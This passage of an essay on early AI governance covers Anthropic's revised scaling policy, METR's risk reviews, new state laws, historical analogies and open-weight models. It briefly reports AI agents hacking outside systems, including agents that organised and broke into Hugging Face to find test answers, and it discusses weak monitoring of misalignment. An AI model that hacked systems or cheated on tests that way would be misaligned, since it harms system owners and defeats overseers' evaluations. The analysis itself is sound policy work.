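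Williams and Freund, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, at first disliked the change but later came round to it. They note that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", while the second, from October 2024, let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. They think the promise was therefore weaker than most readers believed, and that Anthropic had failed to correct the impression. They also accept the company's argument that the promise discouraged it from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, since an admission could mean a pause. They worry that other companies will copy the retreat without the reports. Mowshowitz is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, where he calls the policy a plan of action that the company can change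 at any time, so the public has to rely on trust.

The rule about AI that speeds up AI research shows how hard the thresholds are to apply. Before February 2026, Anthropic had two thresholds for such AI. A model would reach the lower one if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and Anthropic would then have to argue in detail that it had made the risks acceptable. A model would reach the higher one if it could produce two years of AI progress in one year, measured at the average rate from 2018 to 2024. The new policy dropped the lower threshold and the duty attached to it. Anthropic had changed the remaining threshold again by August, according to its *Risk Report* (2026).

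METR's estimate came close to the policy's February wording. It found that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025, a later period than the policy specified for comparison. METR's estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.3 to 3. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that, on her reading of the policy, the threshold already looked crossed (Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 a few days later, it decided that the model had not triggered the threshold. Mowshowitz objected that the company could not say so with confidence after METR's findings. The rule has a serious weakness, because an honest company and an evasive one could both have made that decision.

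OpenAI has been more willing to say that a model crossed a risk threshold. In November 2026 it classed GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in its framework (Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Its 2025 framework required it to halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI released both models with what it described as its strongest safeguards yet, and it alone decides whether they are adequate.

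### What the states kept and what they dropped

Three American states have turned parts of the frameworks into law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report an incident, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, adds annual independent audits from 2028, which no other state requires, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

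All three laws rely on a type of document that the companies invented, a published framework covering dangerous abilities and safeguards. Lawmakers probably would not have come up with it themselves, so the case that these frameworks shaped the law is stronger than it is for most voluntary rules. Anthropic also lobbied for SB 53, and Amodei says the company wanted a stronger version.

The states did not include a provision that could stop a company from releasing a model. In 2024 California's legislature passed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have forbidden developers to release a model with an unreasonable risk of causing a catastrophe, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature passed a similar prohibition in 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed it and brought the act close to California's. None of the three laws limits how dangerous a model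 may be or requires a specific safeguard.

Under SB 53 a company can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but it may rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company that promises a lot therefore takes on more legal risk than one that promises little. Anthropic now has a separate document for legal purposes, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, called it weaker than the Responsible Scaling Policy and complained that nothing in it binds the company's internal use of its models. Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility (Mowshowitz). A $1 million fine is also only 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million, and the leading companies earn many times more.

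Congress could undo the state laws. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which leaked in October 2026, would have overridden much of the states' legislation. Mowshowitz judged it not clearly better than passing nothing. Critics who think early rules serve those who write them can cite that draft, although Anthropic has also asked for the federal government to have the power to block dangerous models, which would restrict its own products.

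### Has anyone been safer?

AI has not caused a catastrophe of the kind the frameworks describe, but that may only be because no model was able to. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low", according to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training.

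The reviewers called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. The review was fairly quick and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic also had the right to veto it, although it removed nothing. Reviewers working under these limits would be expected to err in the company's favour, so their criticisms are stronger evidence than their agreement.

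METR's work on automated research followed a similar course. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models had been low, but considered it plausible that they had already passed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If the risk is low because the models' abilities are limited, it will not stay low while the growth rate of those abilities doubles, and the framework deserves little credit for it.

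The best case that early governance of AI has reduced harm concerns biological weapons. Amodei says that Anthropic has seen and blocked possible attempts to misuse its models to make them, and the blocking programs exist because the 2023 policy called for them. The policy may therefore plausibly have prevented harm, though this rests on the company's word. The same August report disclosed a gap in the classifiers that Anthropic had not noticed for eleven months. Nobody has reported harm from the gap, so it is hard to tell whether the safeguard was preventing much when it worked.

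Some harm has already happened despite the rules. Calvin's list of complaints includes the hacking by OpenAI's models and a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that cases of Claude hacking strangers were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration. Anthropic later retreated from the letter. Until he resigned in October 2026, David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, which outsiders use to judge whether the company keeps its promises. He thinks reformers should look beyond particular rules and laws to the companies' culture. Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, agrees about culture and adds that people determined to get round a rule will always find a way.

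### Did the warnings speed up the building?

Some people blame warnings about powerful AI for helping to bring it about, as others blame warnings about the atomic bomb. In their view, those who gave the warnings persuaded a few ambitious listeners that powerful AI was possible and important, and those listeners then set out to build it before someone worse did.

The founding of three leading laboratories supports the view that warnings about AI sped up its development. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, an early investor, through a conference run by the institute of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They co-founded OpenAI that December. In 2021 a group who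 had left OpenAI, partly over safety, founded Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, who had also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first funding round, of $124 million. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had perhaps "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (AGI is AI as capable as people across most tasks). He may have been teasing an opponent, but his email to Musk was private, so it is less likely to have been written for effect.

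Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing warns investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company is seeking a valuation of more than $2 trillion (Basu), so fear of the technology has apparently not kept investors away.

On the other side, neither the technical advances behind today's AI nor the early competition for specialists depended on anyone worrying about superhuman machines. Neural networks became practical in 2012 because researchers trained them on chips designed for video games. Google, Facebook and the Chinese company Baidu were soon competing for the few specialists, and in 2013 Google paid $44 million for a company of three people. In 2017, Google researchers working on translation developed the design behind today's language models. Chinese laboratories have since kept within months of the leaders without founders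 motivated by that worry.

AI would have arrived anyway, but perhaps not as soon. Google had a capable chatbot in 2021 but did not release it, and it hurried only after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Without OpenAI, the race might have started a year or several years later. Losing that time would be a large setback for early governance, since the 2015 letter came only about twelve years before the AI that Lifland and colleagues forecast for 2027.

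Amodei argues in defence that a careful company at the front can raise the standard for the others, which he calls a "race to the top". The quick spread of safety frameworks after 2023 supports him. His defence weakens if the leader lowers its own standard because the others did not follow far enough, and Anthropic says that is why it dropped the pause. Emails and board minutes would help to settle the charge, which would mostly fail if they showed that investors would have funded the same research under founders who had never read a warning about AI.

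### The four tests

On adoption and obedience, the rules for AI have the following record.

| Early rule | Did the people concerned adopt it? | Did they obey it once it bound them? |
|---|---|---|
| Race avoidance, 2017 | Many leading researchers and executives signed | Little sign of it after 2022 |
| Google's weapons pledge, 2018 | Yes | Yes at first, then withdrawn in 2025 |
| Six-month pause, 2023 | No company did | Nobody stopped |
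| White House promises, 2023 | Sixteen companies | Partly, with scores from 13% to 83% |
| Seoul promises, 2024 | Up to twenty companies | About twelve companies have published frameworks |
| Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 | Yes, with an escape clause | Withdrawn in 2026 before it applied |
| SB 53, 2025 | California's legislature | Too early to tell |

Companies readily promised to publish and to test, and they kept many of those promises. They refused, weakened or withdrew the promises that could have stopped a product. Anthropic's biological safeguards are the main exception, because they came from a written rule and the company has kept them despite losing customers over them.

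There is little evidence that the frameworks reduced harm, since METR attributes the low risk so far mostly to the models' limited capabilities. The blocked attempts at misuse and the absence of any known disaster are some evidence that they helped. But the frameworks did not prevent the hacking incidents of 2026, which occurred in an area where models had become able to cause harm.

Companies differed in whether their rules addressed the right harm. Anthropic's policy was mainly about weapons of mass destruction and automated research. It had listed cyber attacks only as something to keep under assessment, and the February 2026 version removed even that, as Williams and Freund noticed. That same month, Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models, which were so good at finding flaws in software that it held them back from general release until June and gave them to selected partners for defence.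 Amodei thinks the company gave up a good part of a several-month lead by doing this. One of the precautions that set it back most therefore concerned a danger that its framework did not cover. OpenAI's framework had covered cyber attacks since 2023, but its models still hacked outside systems.

Starting in 2027, California will publish yearly summaries of the incidents that companies report, without naming the companies. Outsiders will be able to see whether attacks by AI models become rarer, but not which company's rules were responsible.

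## How far the past cases resemble AI

Companies have been making promises about AI for less than ten years, too short a time to show how such promises fare in the long run, so people argue from older technologies. Advocates of acting early cite the biologists' pause of 1974, advocates of waiting cite the internet, and people who think interests decide the outcome cite the gas declaration of 1899. How much we can learn from each case depends on how closely it resembles AI in the respects that made early rules work or fail.

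### Six features

The entries below are rough judgements. Those on demand are the least reliable, because when nobody did something, it is easy to conclude afterwards that nobody wanted to.

| Case | Who had to hold back | Line | Checking | Demand for what the rule forbade | Substitute | Time left when people acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison gas, 1899 | A few industrial states | Sharp, apart from the gap for canisters | Easy once an army used it | High by 1915 | Ordinary shells, which could not break the deadlock | 16 years |
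| Nuclear weapons, 1968 | Perhaps two dozen states | Sharp for a bomb, disputed for the steps before it | Possible, by tracking uranium and plutonium | High in some states | An ally's protection | None for the five states that had them |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | A small field of biologists | Fairly sharp | Informal, among colleagues | Low for a pause of months | Weakened bacteria | None |
| Fourteen-day limit, 1979 | A few laboratories | Very sharp | Fairly easy, through licences and journals | Moderate since 2016 | Embryo models | 37 years |
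| Ozone, 1987 | A few dozen manufacturers | Sharp, a list of chemicals | Good, from air samples | Moderate | New chemicals within years | Most of the damage lay ahead |
| Climate, 1992 | Almost everyone | A matter of degree | Good, from fuel records | Very high | None on a large scale for decades | Most of the damage lay ahead |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | A few armies | Sharp | Easy once an army used them | Low to moderate | Dazzlers | Very little |
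| Mirror life, 2024 | A few governments and rich funders | Sharp for an organism, disputed for the steps before it | Hard | Low | Single mirror molecules | At least ten years |
| AI, 2026 | Four leading companies, then a crowded field | Blurred | Possible for chips, hard for copied models | Very high | Weaker models, for some purposes | One or two years, on current forecasts |

An agreement among the leading AI companies would need few parties. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, counts four substantial providers of closed models, which customers can use only through the provider. Many more developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

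Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far the best open models trailed by looking back to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026 the leading open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Other methods give longer gaps. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimated about 4.4 months in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. *How far behind are open models?* put the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

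A rule that bound only the four leaders would therefore keep a dangerous ability from everyone else for three to ten months. If development now runs at twice its old speed, as METR estimated for Anthropic, a model three months behind lacks progress that once took six months.

Some past rules relied on things that were easy to identify, such as the fourteenth day of an embryo's development or a chemical like CFC-11, but nobody has a comparable measure of when an AI model becomes dangerous. Anthropic and a METR researcher disagreed this autumn about whether the company had crossed its own threshold. Elisabeth Röhrlich, a historian of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear materials, thinks this difference between AI and nuclear technology is smaller than it looks. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, she points out that most crises over the spread of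 nuclear weapons were about where to draw the line between peaceful and dangerous uses. Governments negotiated that line and settled for methods that states would accept, even though these weren't the most foolproof. But it took them more than a decade after the Second World War to set up the agency.

Checking AI is harder because its most important parts are software. The IAEA has no mandate to monitor AI models and cannot update its safety guidance as fast as AI advances, according to Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace*. Britain's AI Security Institute has about eight times the budget of its American equivalent, which gets about $10 million a year (Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026)).

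Demand for AI is very high. By Bloomberg's count, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending by late October 2026. That total includes leases of up to thirty years and some items unrelated to AI. Only fossil fuels have drawn comparable spending.

Some of this demand may come from fear of rivals. Detrow and Brumfiel (2026), in *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat*, reported for NPR that the heads of the big AI companies agreed in September that development needed to slow down. They were alarmed partly by the hacking by OpenAI's models that summer, when more than a thousand AI agents organised themselves, chose a kind of leader and broke into the company Hugging Face to look for the answers to a test. If each company would slow down as long as the others did, the companies are like the armies that feared blinding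 lasers in enemy hands, and an agreement they could check would change what they do. A company that would rather win is more like Germany when it used poison gas in 1915.

The evidence on substitutes is discouraging, because buyers of refrigerators didn't care which fluid was inside, while buyers of AI pay for the best models. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, closed providers took 96% of the revenue between May and September 2025, although open models cost far less. A company that agreed to sell only last year's model would lose many customers.

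AI also leaves less time than most of the other cases did. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project expect AI to surpass the best human research teams in 2027. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of that at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028, unless someone slows development. Even his forecast leaves less time than the six years between the physicists' secrecy campaign and the first atomic bomb.

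### Counting chips and copying models

People who think AI is governable mostly start from hardware. Developers need tens of thousands of specialised chips to train a leading model, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced ones. Hatz (2025) found this argument in several of the 43 works she surveyed for *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. She reports that scholars compare chips to uranium because both are physical, come from a few suppliers and are essential to the product. One of these scholars, Baker, argued that checking compliance with an AI treaty need not be harder than the nuclear checks that have worked, provided states concentrate on chips and start developing the methods early.

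Concentration can also weaken a government. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warns that the United States may lose power over an AI provider that has become too big to fail. The $3 trillion pays for buildings that inspectors could easily find, but it also gives the owners a strong reason to keep inspectors out.

The counterargument is that although a developer needs a huge data centre to train a model, anyone can copy the finished file. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Economic Warfare & Chinese AI* describes how the Chinese company Z.ai released a leading model under a licence that lets anyone run it forever for free. Nobody can recall such a model if it turns out to be dangerous. Hatz notes that nuclear history has no direct parallel. A country that steals a bomb design still has to find the uranium, whereas someone who downloads a model's parameters has the finished product.

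Developers can also learn from a closed model without stealing it. They train their own model on its answers, which is called distillation. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, judged that distillation explained some of that Chinese open model's progress but nothing close to all of it. Much of the rest came from the model's size. So a ban on distillation would slow developers who are behind but not stop them.

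Size also limits copying. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla calls such a model open but not runnable by most people who hold it. The best open model that fits on one server scored about ten points lower on Mozilla's chart than the best overall, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points lower. A criminal who wanted the strongest open model would have to rent the computers, and the company renting them out could notice.

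That protection gets weaker every year. In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a study for RAND, Sytsma (2026) models what happens as the cost of reproducing an AI ability falls and more people find it worth having. In this model, controls can fail even if no government relaxes them.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that reproducing some ability costs $800 million today and that the cost halves every six months. In two years it will cost $50 million. An export control that quadruples the cost of chips and every other input delays that point by one year, the time it takes the cost to halve twice. To gain another year, the government would have to quadruple costs again.

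Sytsma concludes that such controls give governments time, which they should use to guard whatever people need to turn an ability into harm. For biological weapons, that could mean screening orders for synthetic DNA. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend screening, but they oppose controls on the models themselves. The two sides therefore agree on what to do once the models have spread, but not on whether to delay the spread.

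Which argument matters more depends on the danger. If a model might escape its developers' control while they are still training it, the danger comes from the first laboratory to build one. That laboratory needs many chips, so a rule about chips would apply at the right place and time. If the danger is that thousands of people will misuse a model, controlling the first laboratory gains only the three to ten months an open model takes to catch up.

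### Choosing an analogy to fit a conclusion

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND report, compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. It found that across the four histories, governance worked while the people involved shared norms and failed when they no longer did. Governments could control physical things much more easily than knowledge or software, and they and private organisations had to work together.

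Encryption illustrates all three. In the late 1970s the US National Security Agency (NSA) got a reputation for harassing researchers who published on codes. It responded by talking to universities, which agreed to let it review some research within limits. The agreement broke down over the next two decades, as banks and online shops came to need strong encryption and companies felt that officials were ignoring them. Export controls failed to keep encryption software from determined users abroad. They also led engineers to include deliberately weak codes in some standards, and as late as 2023 researchers found flaws of this kind in emergency services' radios.

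The internet is a more encouraging case. The US government paid for the early research and handed the main network to private companies in 1995. Engineers write the internet's standards through an open process, and their organisation once refused a US request to make lawful surveillance easier. Vermeer calls the internet perhaps the best case for private-sector leadership, but adds that a different early design for its address system might have made censorship harder for authoritarian governments.

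Vermeer matches these histories to three possible futures. If AI is dangerous and expensive, and depends on physical things that inspectors can monitor, an international agency like the IAEA might suit it. If AI poses little risk, governments could leave it mostly to private bodies, as they did with the internet. If it is dangerous but cheap, Vermeer favours shared norms like those biologists built, and warns against repeating past encryption policy.

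The figures on open-weight models suggest that an ability can move from one of these futures to another. When a leading company first achieves it, it is expensive and confined to a few data centres, but within a year anyone can download a model that has it. An agency modelled on the IAEA could govern the first stage but would have little control over the second.

In 2024 Vermeer wrote that a moratorium on AI research was unlikely to succeed without agreement about the risks. Later events partly tested this claim. By September 2026 the heads of the leading companies agreed that the risks justified slowing down, but Anthropic released a more powerful model two months later. Agreement may be necessary, but it wasn't enough for companies with this much to lose.

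Hatz's review defends the nuclear comparison. Critics say that AI is software with thousands of uses, that private companies lead its development, and that nothing like Hiroshima has united governments in fear of it. Hatz answers that the comparison can be useful in three ways even if the technologies differ. It supplies concepts, such as deterrence, for describing rivalry between states. It offers warnings, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union saw as an attempt to preserve America's lead. It also makes bold proposals more credible, because serious people once considered giving all dangerous nuclear work to an international body.

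The first two uses are sound, but the third is a way to win an argument and gives no evidence that the proposal would work. The review also left out works that made no recommendations for AI. A study of the bomb that found no lessons for AI policy was therefore less likely to be included, so the 43 works probably make the analogy look more useful than it is.

Vermeer observes that people already use analogies for AI to justify the policies they propose. The RAND report partly shares this problem, since its four technologies were chosen mainly because influential people were citing them. It therefore omits ozone, where governance probably did the most good. It also classes genetic engineering as having no military use at the time of the 1975 meeting, although some of the Soviet delegates worked on weapons.

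*Good governance as a response to discontents?* examined 49 AI policy documents from 2016 to 2018 and found that some used past technologies selectively. One, which Adam Thierer co-wrote, presented the commercial internet of the 1990s as a model for AI policy but left out surveillance and the people who had no access. Arguing for regulation instead, Sam Altman of OpenAI told the US Senate in 2023 that the IAEA was a precedent for regulating AI. Röhrlich notes that President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA partly to make nuclear technology respectable despite its risks. An agency for AI might do the same for Altman's industry.

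Leaving out one feature can change which past case AI seems to resemble. If we compare only the number of leading suppliers and their dependence on physical inputs, AI looks like the ozone problem and a treaty looks feasible. If we also compare demand, AI looks more like climate change. We can test people who use an analogy by asking whether they would accept the parts that don't suit them. Altman would have to accept foreign inspectors in OpenAI's data centres, and Thierer would have to accept the privacy laws that many countries eventually passed.

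### Early and late questions about AI

A single analogy for AI also hides that its problems are at different stages. Some are already late in Collingridge's sense, meaning the technology has become hard to change, while others concern machines that don't exist yet.

| Question | Stage in December 2026 | Past cases that bear on it most |
|---|---|---|
| Training on copyrighted work | Late, since companies have built their products on it | Engineered crops, the motor car |
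| Hacking with the help of AI | Harm has begun and is growing | The early internet, encryption |
| AI that builds its own successors | Companies have taken the early steps but not the last | Mirror life, the atomic bomb |
| Handing political decisions to superintelligent AI | Nobody can do it yet | The fourteen-day limit, the Baruch Plan |

AI companies had already trained models on publishers' work by the time publishers organised against it. In November 2023 the head of an American news publishers' association complained that AI companies were using articles without payment or permission, and some news organisations were suing while others negotiated (Axios (2023)). In June 2025 two California judges ruled for AI companies on whether training was fair use, though one said such copying would often be illegal. Anthropic settled a separate claim over pirated books for $1.5 billion, less than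 0.1% of the valuation it sought for its stock market listing.

With AI, as with engineered crops, the question of who owns what came up after companies had invested. The history of the car is somewhat reassuring, because regulators made cars cleaner long after they were on the road. Courts can likewise still order AI companies to pay authors, but they are much less likely to make the companies destroy their models.

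Hacking is at an earlier stage. Burnham told Parliament, The Straits Times reported, that there were more AI-assisted cyber attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, and that AI tools had probably helped whoever attacked Britain's benefits ministry that month. Engineers dealt with the internet's first self-spreading programs by repairing software faster, and most of that experience applies directly to AI-assisted attacks. The history of encryption is a warning against trying to ban the tools, because defenders need them too.

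The time to decide how to govern AI that builds AI is running out quickly. Anthropic said in its stock market filing that each Claude model speeds up the development of the next, and that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September. Amodei said in November that "we may want limits" on AI that creates new versions of itself, and that he didn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive leading models alone. He did not say where the limit should be, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*.

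Biologists face the same problem with mirror life. They agree that nobody should create a mirror organism but disagree about whether to build a mirror ribosome. Oehm's warning against drawing the line just short of disaster applies here too. But few people need the intermediate steps towards mirror life, whereas the leading AI companies now use the intermediate steps towards AI that builds itself in their everyday work. In that respect, AI research is closer to the atomic physics of 1940, when each side feared that the other would build a bomb first.

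In November 2026, industry leaders argued about the most distant question, whether humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent systems. Axios reported a view, said to be common inside Anthropic, that it should. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, had written that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman had called the loss of human control "a terrible sales pitch", even in exchange for a cure for cancer. Amodei replied that it was absurd to attribute the idea to him. He called AI that governs society a terrible idea, and distinguished it from AI that drives a car or designs a cancer drug (NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*).

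All three men publicly oppose a handover, but like the diplomats who banned gas shells in 1899, they give up nothing by doing so. Amodei's distinction is also harder to apply than a fourteen-day limit. In February, as The Straits Times recalled, he said people would want to hand cases over to AI when lives and safety were at stake. Decisions about hospital beds, prison sentences and air strikes fall between driving a car and running a country, and institutions could hand them over one at a time. A rule requiring a person to approve every decision would be easy to check, but a person who approved whatever the machine recommended would satisfy it.

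The agreement on human control of AI that Britain wants is called the Manchester Compact, and Burnham hopes the G20's leaders will sign it at their summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027 (IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*). 10 Downing Street lists four "guardrails":

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
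- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third cover steps that leading companies have already promised to take, at least in part, and that several American states require. The fourth is difficult because models can be copied, and nobody can keep a downloadable model from bad actors. The first could stop a company from doing something profitable, so how precisely the negotiators define "control" matters most. The AI Security Institute intends to publish draft standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

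The talks may stall where the Baruch Plan did, because the United States and China lead in AI and each will ask whether the text preserves the other's advantage. Boudreaux, a scholar in Hatz's review, argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. He doubts that the leading AI powers have reached a similar understanding. In September President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, but after meeting Xi Jinping in November he said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary.

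Time may be a bigger obstacle than rivalry. Burnham has admitted that the world can't wait for the summit. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher during 2027, but the leaders will meet only five weeks before that year ends.
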